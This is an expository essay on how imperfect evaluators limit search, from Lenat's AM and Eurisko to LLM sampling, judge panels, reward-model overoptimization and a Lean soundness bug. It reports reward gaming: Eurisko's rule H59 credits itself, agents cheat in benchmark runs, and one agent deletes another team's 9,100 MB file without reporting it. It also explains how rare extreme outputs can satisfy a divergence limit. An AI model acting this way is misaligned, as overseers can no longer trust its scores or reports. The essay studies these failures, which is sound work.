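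AM's early success therefore owed a lot to a high base rate. Its definitions later grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to code that long seldom produced anything meaningful. Lenat and Brown (1984) give the same explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. This supports Ventura and Brown's advice to search for short programs, but that advice works only while good ideas remain short in the chosen language.

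If weak rules were the problem, AM needed better judgment. If long definitions were the problem, it needed a language in which good candidates were common. Lenat's later work offers some evidence for the second explanation. He first tried to find new rules by having AM's methods alter existing ones, and the results were terrible. The code in each rule came in large blocks, often more than a page long. Over six years he divided these blocks into small labeled pieces, reducing the average length from 60 lines to 3. The same kinds of alteration then began to produce many good rules. But he changed much else during those years, so this was not a controlled comparison.

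Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna questioned whether AM's success needed such an explanation. In *A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), they found that the general description of AM in Lenat's thesis did not match the details given there. They argued that some important steps, including the one that led to numbers, depended on special-purpose rules rather than the simple, uniform process the thesis described. The thesis has other such inconsistencies. Lenat writes that AM received no help from its user during its best run, but his summary of the run records that the user supplied efficient methods for finding square roots and divisors.

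This makes it hard to tell how much of the judgment came from AM and how much from Lenat. Other researchers could have found out by rebuilding the program and changing one part at a time. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observes that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared. He adds that Lenat was unusual in trying to explain why, since AI researchers tended to drop a project after showing a few examples.

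### Eurisko

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated its own rules as concepts that it could rate, alter and combine. Its ratings ran from 0 to 1,000. When it designed fleets of spaceships for a war game, it gave each weapon one rating for its value in battle and another for its value to the program's research. The energy gun's battle rating fell from 500 to 100 after dozens of simulated fights, because ships with enough armor were immune to it. Its research rating fell only from 500 to 400, after attempts to find analogies with other weapons failed.

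In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat calls heuristics "compiled hindsight", and Eurisko's rules often began as records of failure. Eurisko once altered a rule by replacing "and" with "or" in the condition for using it. The condition was then met much more often, but the rule was not useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted the new version. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each a limited chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. One of the surviving rules prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a rule, so Eurisko could reject similar changes without trying them.

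The war game suited this method because a simulated battle took only 2 to 30 minutes. A fleet could include up to a hundred different ships with about 50 design choices each, so systematic search was impossible. Eurisko made random changes at first, then drew lessons from the winners to guide further changes. One lesson was to choose designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, such as 96 ships when the limit was 100. Eurisko's fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules to exclude its strangest features, but a new fleet won again in 1982. By the time Lenat reported these wins, the program had used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the game.

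Lenat did some of the evaluating here as well. About every 12 hours of machine time, he removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

Results elsewhere depended heavily on the field. In elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. It rated 200 of them as interesting, and people who inspected them agreed, but it found no powerful new rules specific to set theory or number theory. In the design of three-dimensional computer chips, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat considered this a suitable rate for such a program, because the search would have been hopeless in the 1980s at one in a billion and unnecessary at one in five.

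One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko raised the worth of rules credited with good results, so H59 earned a high rating without contributing anything. (Other systems exploit their scores in similar ways, which is a general danger when a search selects for high scores.) The problem was hard to fix because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard. Lenat eventually moved part of the code into a section that the rest of the program could not change.

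H59 exposed a weakness in rating ideas by their record. A record is useful only if the program can tell which rule caused a success. AM did not have this problem, because it rated only tasks and concepts and did not track how well its rules performed.

### Novelty and usefulness in language models

Eurisko needed rules to make its alterations meaningful, whereas a language model learns from examples which combinations make sense. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, tested how well such models produce combinations that are both novel and useful, and whether larger models do better. They created an artificial network of concepts joined by labeled links and trained small language models on the individual links. They asked each model for a path between two concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. The model had to recall the links from its training.

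The novelty of a path is its number of steps plus the average surprise of its labels, where a label with frequency w has a surprise of −log w. Its utility increases with the number of constraints, which are labels it must use or avoid, but is zero if the path breaks any of them. The creativity score is novelty times utility. Suppose a path has two steps, with labels of frequency 0.5 and 0.25, and all the adjustable weights in the formulas are 1. Its average surprise is about 1.04, so its novelty is about 3.04. If the task requires one label and bans another, and the path meets both constraints, its utility is (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 4 and its creativity score is about 12.2.

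Like Simonton, Schapiro and colleagues multiply novelty by usefulness, but they treat surprise as part of novelty and have no equivalent of v. A program can score each path as soon as the model produces it, so nobody has to rate it in advance. The experiment therefore measures how well the model generates high-scoring paths.

The researchers tested models with about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Creativity scores rose with size and with the amount of training, but at every size, paths became less novel as the number of constraints increased. The researchers suggest that this tradeoff may explain why language models often propose research ideas that sound original but are impractical, and they doubt that making models larger will be enough to solve the problem.

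That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The largest model in the experiment was tiny by current standards, and the network was artificial. Part of the tradeoff may also come from the task itself. Adding a constraint only rules out paths, so even a perfect solver could lose its most novel one. Measuring how much of the decline comes from the models would require comparing their paths with the most novel valid paths in the network.

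The change in the models' errors is more informative. The great majority of the smaller models' failures involved concepts or links that did not exist. Such failures fell sharply at 100 million parameters, and errors in the logic of the path became almost as common. An evaluator can catch an invented link by looking it up, but has to follow the whole path to find a mistake in its logic. A better generator may therefore make fewer mistakes, but ones that take more work to find.

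## What happens when an imperfect test meets rare good candidates

Many evaluators only accept or reject. A program passes or fails its tests, and a committee funds a proposal or turns it down. When good candidates are rare, such an evaluator can accept mostly bad ones, as the chemist did with the battery list, even if it is much more accurate than the chemist.

### Precision

Suppose one candidate in a thousand is good, and a test accepts 90% of the good candidates and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are good, and the test accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 999 of the 99,900 bad ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 accepted candidates are good, so the precision is 8.3%.

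The same calculation works for any base rate p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f. A candidate is both good and accepted with probability tp, and both bad and accepted with probability f(1 − p). Precision is therefore

tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

In the example, accepting every good candidate (t = 1) would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half of the accepted candidates to be good, f(1 − p) has to equal tp, so f must fall from 1% to about 0.09%, and for nine in ten to be good, it must fall to 0.01%. A better generator can help just as much. If good candidates were ten times as common, precision would rise to 48% with the same test. Whether an error rate of 1% is low enough therefore depends on how it compares with p.

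### Success with many candidates

People often need only one good candidate, but low precision can still matter even if they can keep generating more. Suppose a system draws N independent candidates, tests them all and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the test accepts none, the system fails. Let a = tp be the chance that a candidate is good and accepted, and s = tp + f(1 − p) the chance that it is accepted at all.

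Choosing an accepted candidate at random is equivalent to testing the candidates in order and submitting the first one that passes, because their order means nothing. The system submits a good candidate at position k if the test rejects the first k − 1 and the next one is both good and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × a. Adding this up for every position from 1 to N gives

success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

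*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and a version for several generators. The first factor is the precision, and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. More candidates increase only the second factor, which cannot exceed 1, so the chance of success cannot exceed a/s. The table shows the result for p = 0.001, t = 0.9 and f = 0.01, and for a similar test with no false positives.

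| Candidates | Coverage | Success when f = 1% | Success when f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.86% | 0.90% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.3% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 8.3% | 98.9% |

A pool of 5,000 candidates contains about five good ones. The test accepts four or five of these along with about fifty bad ones, and the system cannot distinguish the good from the bad. Drawing another 5,000 doubles both groups, so the chance that an accepted candidate is good stays the same.

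With ten candidates, the imperfect test does almost as well as the one without false positives, because when a bad candidate passes, there is rarely a good one for it to displace. A small trial can therefore look promising even if success would level off at a low rate with more candidates. Iyengar simulated an imperfect test and fitted a standard growth curve to the first 32 samples for each problem. The curve kept rising after success had leveled off, and its forecasts for up to 8,192 samples were off by 7.6 percentage points on average.

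With a single candidate, a test can only lower the success rate, because all it can do is reject. In one set of attempts to fix software bugs, having a language model judge each fix reduced the share of bugs solved on the first try from 32.5% to 25.1%. A test can still be worth using if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Testing more candidates takes time but can make up for false rejections, whereas a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. If t fell from 0.9 to 0.45 and f were zero, testing about twice as many candidates would give the same success rate. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found the same asymmetry when dividing a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Using a related model's record to choose which problem to try next raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Most of that gain remained when the test rejected 20% of right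 answers, but almost all of it disappeared when the test accepted 5% of wrong ones.

### Coverage and majority voting

Interest in repeated sampling grew partly out of *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from the models of the time. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, where coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Another model solved 15.9% of a collection of real software bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. In the software-bug experiment, the same tests selected the fixes and graded them, so any false positives counted as successes.

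Brown and colleagues also used 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions. They had no automatic test for these problems that could select an answer without knowing the solution. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways to choose an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one a scoring model rated highest, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. The accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar reanalyzed the same samples in October 2026 and found that majority voting stalls near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Newer models do much better on such problems, but voting can still fail whenever a model's most common answer is wrong.

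Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why the vote stalls. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A thousand samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but it will almost never win the vote, whereas a single sample is right 30% of the time. More sampling helps the vote only when the right answer is the most common one, and in their analysis the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples.

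They conclude that the bottleneck is recognizing a right answer rather than generating one. This fits the MATH results, but not Gemma-2B's results on contest problems. After 10,000 attempts, it had produced no correct program for about 93% of those problems, so even a perfect evaluator could not have solved them by choosing among its attempts.

### Answers that pass only after many failures

The success formula assumes that every candidate has the same chance of being good, but problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates 61% from the rates for individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The base rate on those problems is tiny, so the ceiling is low.

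A system that resamples until an answer passes a test finishes the easy problems quickly and spends the rest of its attempts on the hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, model this with two kinds of programming task, using figures they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total. Llama solves them on 87% of its attempts and solves hard tasks on 13%. The test accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

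With these figures, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. The share falls to 58% when the first pass comes on the second attempt, and to 42% when it comes on the third. It falls even though the model and the test are no worse than before, because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard, and an accepted answer to a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues looked for this pattern in mathematics. They had the model Qwen3-8B answer each problem up to eight times and accepted any response whose final answer matched the official one. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted response and one rejected one. From each group, they took 100 accepted responses at random and gave each to one of three mathematics PhDs, who did not know which group it came from.

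| Attempts needed | False, according to the mathematicians | False, according to a 32-billion-parameter model | False, according to a 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance with samples of this size, but the difference between 28% and 49% is unlikely to be. "False" includes responses that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, so the figures would be lower for someone who needed only the answer. Both language models rated 1,000 responses per group, and their ratings showed the same trend, but they marked a far smaller share as false than the mathematicians did.

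Rao and colleagues also prove that the trend follows from Bayes' theorem if the test accepts all right answers and a fixed share of wrong ones. Suppose the test accepts 1% of wrong answers, and 1% of the model's answers to some problem pass. False positives alone would explain that pass rate, so there is little reason to think the model can solve the problem.

An earlier check by Brown and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They read 105 answers that matched the official solutions to grade-school problems, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. It was sound in all 30 answers to problems the model nearly always solved, and in 11 of 15 answers to problems it solved at most 10% of the time. Three of the other four matched an official solution that was wrong.

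When wrong answers are harmful, stopping early can be better even if sampling itself carries no penalty. Stroebl and colleagues gave a model one point for each correct program it submitted, took points away for each wrong one, and gave nothing when no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty it was zero, because submitting nothing was better than risking a wrong answer. With small penalties, though, some models could benefit from many more attempts than others, and the researchers could not explain why.

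### Weak and strong generators

The ceiling also limits how far a weak model can compensate by trying more often. Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of short programming tasks, each with a standard set of tests and a much larger extended set. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

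Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. Several models' accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Those models could not match GPT-4o by resampling, however many attempts they made. The researchers point out that using the same tests to select and grade the programs hides this gap.

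Stroebl and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision, while Iyengar defines it as f, the share of wrong programs that the test accepts. With these different definitions, Iyengar's result for one of these sets of tasks looks like the opposite of theirs. Iyengar's rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose steadily with ability across 17 models.

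Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. Suppose also that the tests accept every correct program, along with 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's. Precision is then 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model makes far fewer mistakes, but the tests miss a larger share of them. The larger models in Schapiro and colleagues' study similarly made errors that took more work to find. Someone who measured f with an old generator and kept using that value after switching to a better one would therefore overestimate the gain in precision, so Iyengar recommends measuring f again after each change.

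### Judges that share mistakes

If one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take a vote. In theory, a majority of independent judges who are each right more often than not becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Judges that make the same mistakes are worth less. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent votes they provide is roughly

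n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

However many judges there are, this cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the label that 100 people chose most often as correct. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Voting cannot correct these shared errors, though some of these "mistakes" are defensible readings because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

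More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small models with two kinds of prompt each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

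Even so, the majority vote of those three was right on 93.3% of the pairs, more than any other panel on that benchmark. On a second, safety benchmark, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models scored 71.3%, against 68.0% for the three. The effective number of votes therefore doesn't determine which panel is most accurate. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labeling e-commerce data, provides another counterexample to Kohli's result. It estimates that the system's 21 judge configurations provide about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

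Extra votes can also lower precision. In an example from Iyengar, wrong answers fall into two groups. A judge accepts those in the first group, which makes up 60% of them, 75% of the time, and those in the second only 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of all wrong answers. A large panel accepts nearly all of the first group and rejects nearly all of the second, so it accepts about 60%. If 40% of the candidates are good and the judges always agree on those, accepting 90% of them, precision falls from 56% to 50%. In general, extra votes lower precision if they increase the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones.

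This happened with real judges, but the effect was small. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language models. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average barely changed, and the success rate changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised the success rate by 4.8 points. The case for more votes therefore depends on whether most wrong answers are accepted by most judges. A few hundred labeled examples are enough to check this.

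Adding more tests from the same source can fail in a similar way. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies code generation from requests that contain a false premise, with an evaluator that writes its own tests. On one benchmark, going from 5 tests to 30 almost never stopped the selector from choosing a wrong program when one of the 64 candidates was right. On another, the extra tests helped only modestly. The paper attributes the problem to contaminated evidence rather than too few tests, since a wrong program can pass all thirty tests if they are based on the same misunderstanding.

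### Tests with no false positives

These ceilings exist only when f is above zero. If a test never accepts a bad candidate, a and s are equal, precision is 100%, and the success formula becomes 1 − (1 − tp)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge this exception and give proof checkers as the example. Brown and colleagues found that coverage translates directly into success when a checker can verify each formal proof.

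On most of the programming-contest problems that Iyengar examined, the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a minority they accepted many. A system that resamples can therefore do very well on most problems and still have a low ceiling on the rest. Averaging f over all the problems would hide this difference.

A search can still fail after false positives are removed, because the test may also reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected at least one program listed as correct. More sampling can make up for such rejections only if the test accepts some correct solution that the generator can produce.

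A perfect test can also be too slow. With p = 0.001 and t = 0.9, finding one good candidate takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,100 tests, which is far too many for a laboratory that tests one battery a week.

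## What happens when search picks the highest score

A pass-or-fail test can accept fifty candidates and provide no way to choose among them. If the evaluator gives scores instead, best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate. How good that candidate is depends on how much of its score is value and how much is error.

### The best of N

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The values follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations better than the average candidate. The errors are also normally distributed, with average 0 and standard deviation σ, and are unrelated to the values.

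The scores then have a variance of 1 + σ². Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 2.51 for N = 100. The highest score will average m × √(1 + σ²), but only part of it is value. Value contributes 1 of the 1 + σ² units of variance, and with normal distributions it makes up the same share of any score on average. A candidate with score s therefore has an expected value of s ÷ (1 + σ²). Putting the two together gives

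expected value of the top-scored candidate = m ÷ √(1 + σ²)

| Candidates | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.44 | 2.72 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.35 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

A judge with σ = 1 who scores 100 candidates gets an expected value of 1.77, while a judge with σ = 3 who scores a million gets only 1.54. Cutting the error to a third therefore helps more than searching ten thousand times as many candidates. The worse judge would need more than 50 million candidates to match the better one. As in Jones's model, the best draw from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, and going from a hundred candidates to a million less than doubles m.

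Once the judge is good, expanding the search helps more than improving the judge. Going from σ = 0.5 to a perfect judge raises the expected value by only 12%, while going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by 54%.

When the error is three times as large as the variation in value, the correlation between score and value is 0.32. Chan and Schunn found a slightly lower correlation, 0.29, between experts' ratings of impact and feasibility, so someone who picked the most feasible proposal in the hope of a large impact would be relying on a similarly inaccurate score.

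Scoring the same candidate repeatedly also helps if the errors are independent each time. Averaging nine scores cuts the error to a third, so scoring each of 100 candidates nine times would turn the judge with σ = 3 into one with σ = 1. The candidate chosen using those 900 scores would be better, on average, than one chosen from a million candidates scored once each.

### The optimizer's curse

The winning score also overstates the winner's value. With σ = 3 and a million candidates, the winner scores about 15.4 on average, ten times its expected true value. This bias comes from choosing the highest score, because a candidate is more likely to win if the judge's error raised its score. Over all candidates, the judge's errors average zero.

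The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It occurs even in small searches. If three projects are all worth zero and someone estimates each with an error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so the chosen project will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

The remedy is to shrink each score toward the average, which in this model means dividing it by 1 + σ². If every score is equally uncertain, this corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores are more uncertain than others, it can change which candidate ranks highest. A candidate that scores 4 with σ = 1 has an expected value of 2, while one that scores 6 with σ = 3 has an expected value of only 0.6.

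Ignoring such differences can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose a judge scores 100 candidates, half with σ = 1 and half with σ = 3. The highest score almost always comes from the σ = 3 group, so the winner's expected value is about 0.71. Discarding that group without judging it and picking the highest score from the other 50 would raise the expected value to 1.59.

Searches for new ideas are especially prone to this mistake, because ranking by raw scores favors the unfamiliar combinations that judges understand least. Shrinking the scores toward the average fixes that, but it brings back Simonton's problem, because excellent unfamiliar ideas then look average.

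### Errors with heavy tails

So far, a higher score has always meant a higher expected value, even with a bad judge. This can fail if the judge's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

A candidate with a score of 10 could have a value of 3 and an error of 7, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. A value of 0 is about 90 times as common as a value of 3. But if the errors are normal with σ = 1, an error of 7 is more than 100 billion times as likely as an error of 10, so the candidate's value is far more likely to be 3 than 0. If the errors instead follow a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ (for x above 1), an error of 7 is only about four times as likely as an error of 10, and the candidate is probably ordinary.

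The next table gives the expected value of the top-scored candidate under each kind of error. The judge with Pareto errors is slightly more accurate by the usual measure, since its errors have a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Candidates | Normal errors, σ = 1 | Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.04 |

With a million candidates, the Pareto judge does barely better than picking one at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that error and value are independent, and consider candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t. If the error has a heavy enough tail and the value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average value of these candidates approaches the population average as t increases. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value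 has no upper limit, the selected candidates' average value grows without bound.

The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The theorem adds that how badly the measure fails depends on whether value or error has the heavier tail. If value has a heavy tail and error a thin one, a very high score almost certainly reflects high value. Even a crude judge may therefore recognize the biggest discoveries in a field where a few are worth thousands of times as much as the rest.

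Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard, which is to penalize a language model trained for high scores if it moves too far from its original behavior. Kwa and colleagues show that a model could satisfy any such limit and still reach any average score by giving its usual answers nearly all the time and an extremely high-scoring one very rarely. If one answer in a thousand scores 10,000, the average rises by about 10, even though the model's behavior has barely changed.

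To test whether real errors look like this, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They collected scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model, and the distribution looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 strings of random text were harder to classify because of an outlier. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but found only modestly higher scores, in text that a language model would almost never write.

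These tests are reassuring about the two reward models they cover. But a thin-tailed score only suggests that the error is thin-tailed, and the favorable theorem also requires the error to be independent of value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this independence holds in practice.

### A score that rises while value falls

Two years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured how search against a reward model can go wrong. Paying people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. Then they generated many responses to each request with models from the GPT-3 family, picked the one that a small reward model scored highest,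 and checked that response's gold score.

As N increased, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. It followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd), where d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection moves the output away from what the generator normally produces. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy reduce that gain as d grows. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to 60,000.

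The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The decline is gentle because d grows very slowly with the number of candidates. If the peak came at 1,000 candidates, the formula would predict that searching through 60,000 loses only about 9% of the gain, and that the gain disappears at around 50 billion. For best-of-N, the main problems with searching too far are wasted computing time and an overestimate of how good the winner is. Reinforcement learning against the score can move a model much further from its starting point, and there too the gold score rose and then fell.

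Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because with such errors the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Either the errors had some other distribution or the proxies were systematically wrong. Kwa and colleagues later found thin tails in other reward models, which makes systematic errors the more likely explanation, but evidence from different models cannot settle the question.

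The exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The gold standard was a GPT-3 model, so it may have shared weaknesses with the models trained to imitate it, and people might have noticed failures that it missed. Not every later experiment found a decline. When Brown and colleagues used a reward model to choose among up to 10,000 answers to mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off instead.

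### When search finds a flaw in the evaluator

Averaging repeated scores of the same candidate reduces random noise, because the noise changes each time. It doesn't correct a flaw that makes the evaluator give the same wrong score every time. Eurisko's self-crediting rule kept its high rating because of such a flaw, so averaging nine ratings would have been no more accurate than using one.

A rare flaw can be harmless in a small search and ruinous in a large one. Suppose a fraction q of candidates happens to trigger a flaw that gives them a higher score than any honest candidate could get, and that these candidates are only average in value. The search then finds something worthwhile only if none of the N candidates triggers the flaw, so the expected value of the winner is

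(1 − q)ᴺ × m ÷ √(1 + σ²)

With σ = 1 and one such candidate in 10,000, this is 1.76 for a hundred candidates and 2.07 for a thousand. It drops to 1.00 for ten thousand and practically zero for a hundred thousand. Someone who tested the evaluator on a hundred candidates would have a 99% chance of not seeing the problem.

The formula also assumes that q stays constant. A generator that learns from its scores will produce more of whatever scores well, including candidates that trigger the flaw, so training on a flawed score can make a rare failure common.

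Language models that carry out tasks on their own often find such flaws. Developers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's results for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

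"Cheating" here includes reaching a goal at someone else's expense, as well as fooling a scorer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. An evaluator that measured only free space would give that agent full marks.

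Even the lowest of these rates matters if someone selects by score. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of its runs, and every run that cheats outscores every honest one. Someone who runs it a hundred times and keeps the highest-scoring run has a 55% chance of keeping one that cheated. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%. This is a worst case, since not all cheating raises the score and not all tasks offer an opportunity to cheat. But according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan also thinks the rate should be very close to zero, because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

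Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also ranks Claude Opus 5.5 as far less likely to cheat than Grok, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists their rates there as 11% and 78%. Neither set of numbers can therefore be used as q for a particular search. Finding q requires inspecting the top-scoring results of that search, where the cheating will be concentrated.

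### A false proof that Lean accepted

Proof checkers are supposed to accept only valid proofs, but bugs in their code can let invalid ones through. In July 2026, a bug led the proof checker Lean to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

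Ramana Kumar produced the supposed disproof with the help of AI and published it on July 25. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that makes the final check on a proof. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean lets people define new kinds of mathematical object, and the kernel turns some of these definitions into simpler ones before it checks them. If part of a definition was not used anywhere else, it could be dropped in this step, so the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove a false statement, from which any theorem follows.

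Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. The release notes for Lean (2026) warn that the bug worked even against Comparator, the tool they recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

A mathematician would have been very unlikely to trigger this bug by accident. Lean's usual front end catches the invalid expression, so the proof had to include a small program that sent the definition directly to the kernel. The false positive rate for ordinary errors could therefore be practically zero even though someone searching for a false proof could still find one, so a single value of f can't describe an evaluator in both situations.

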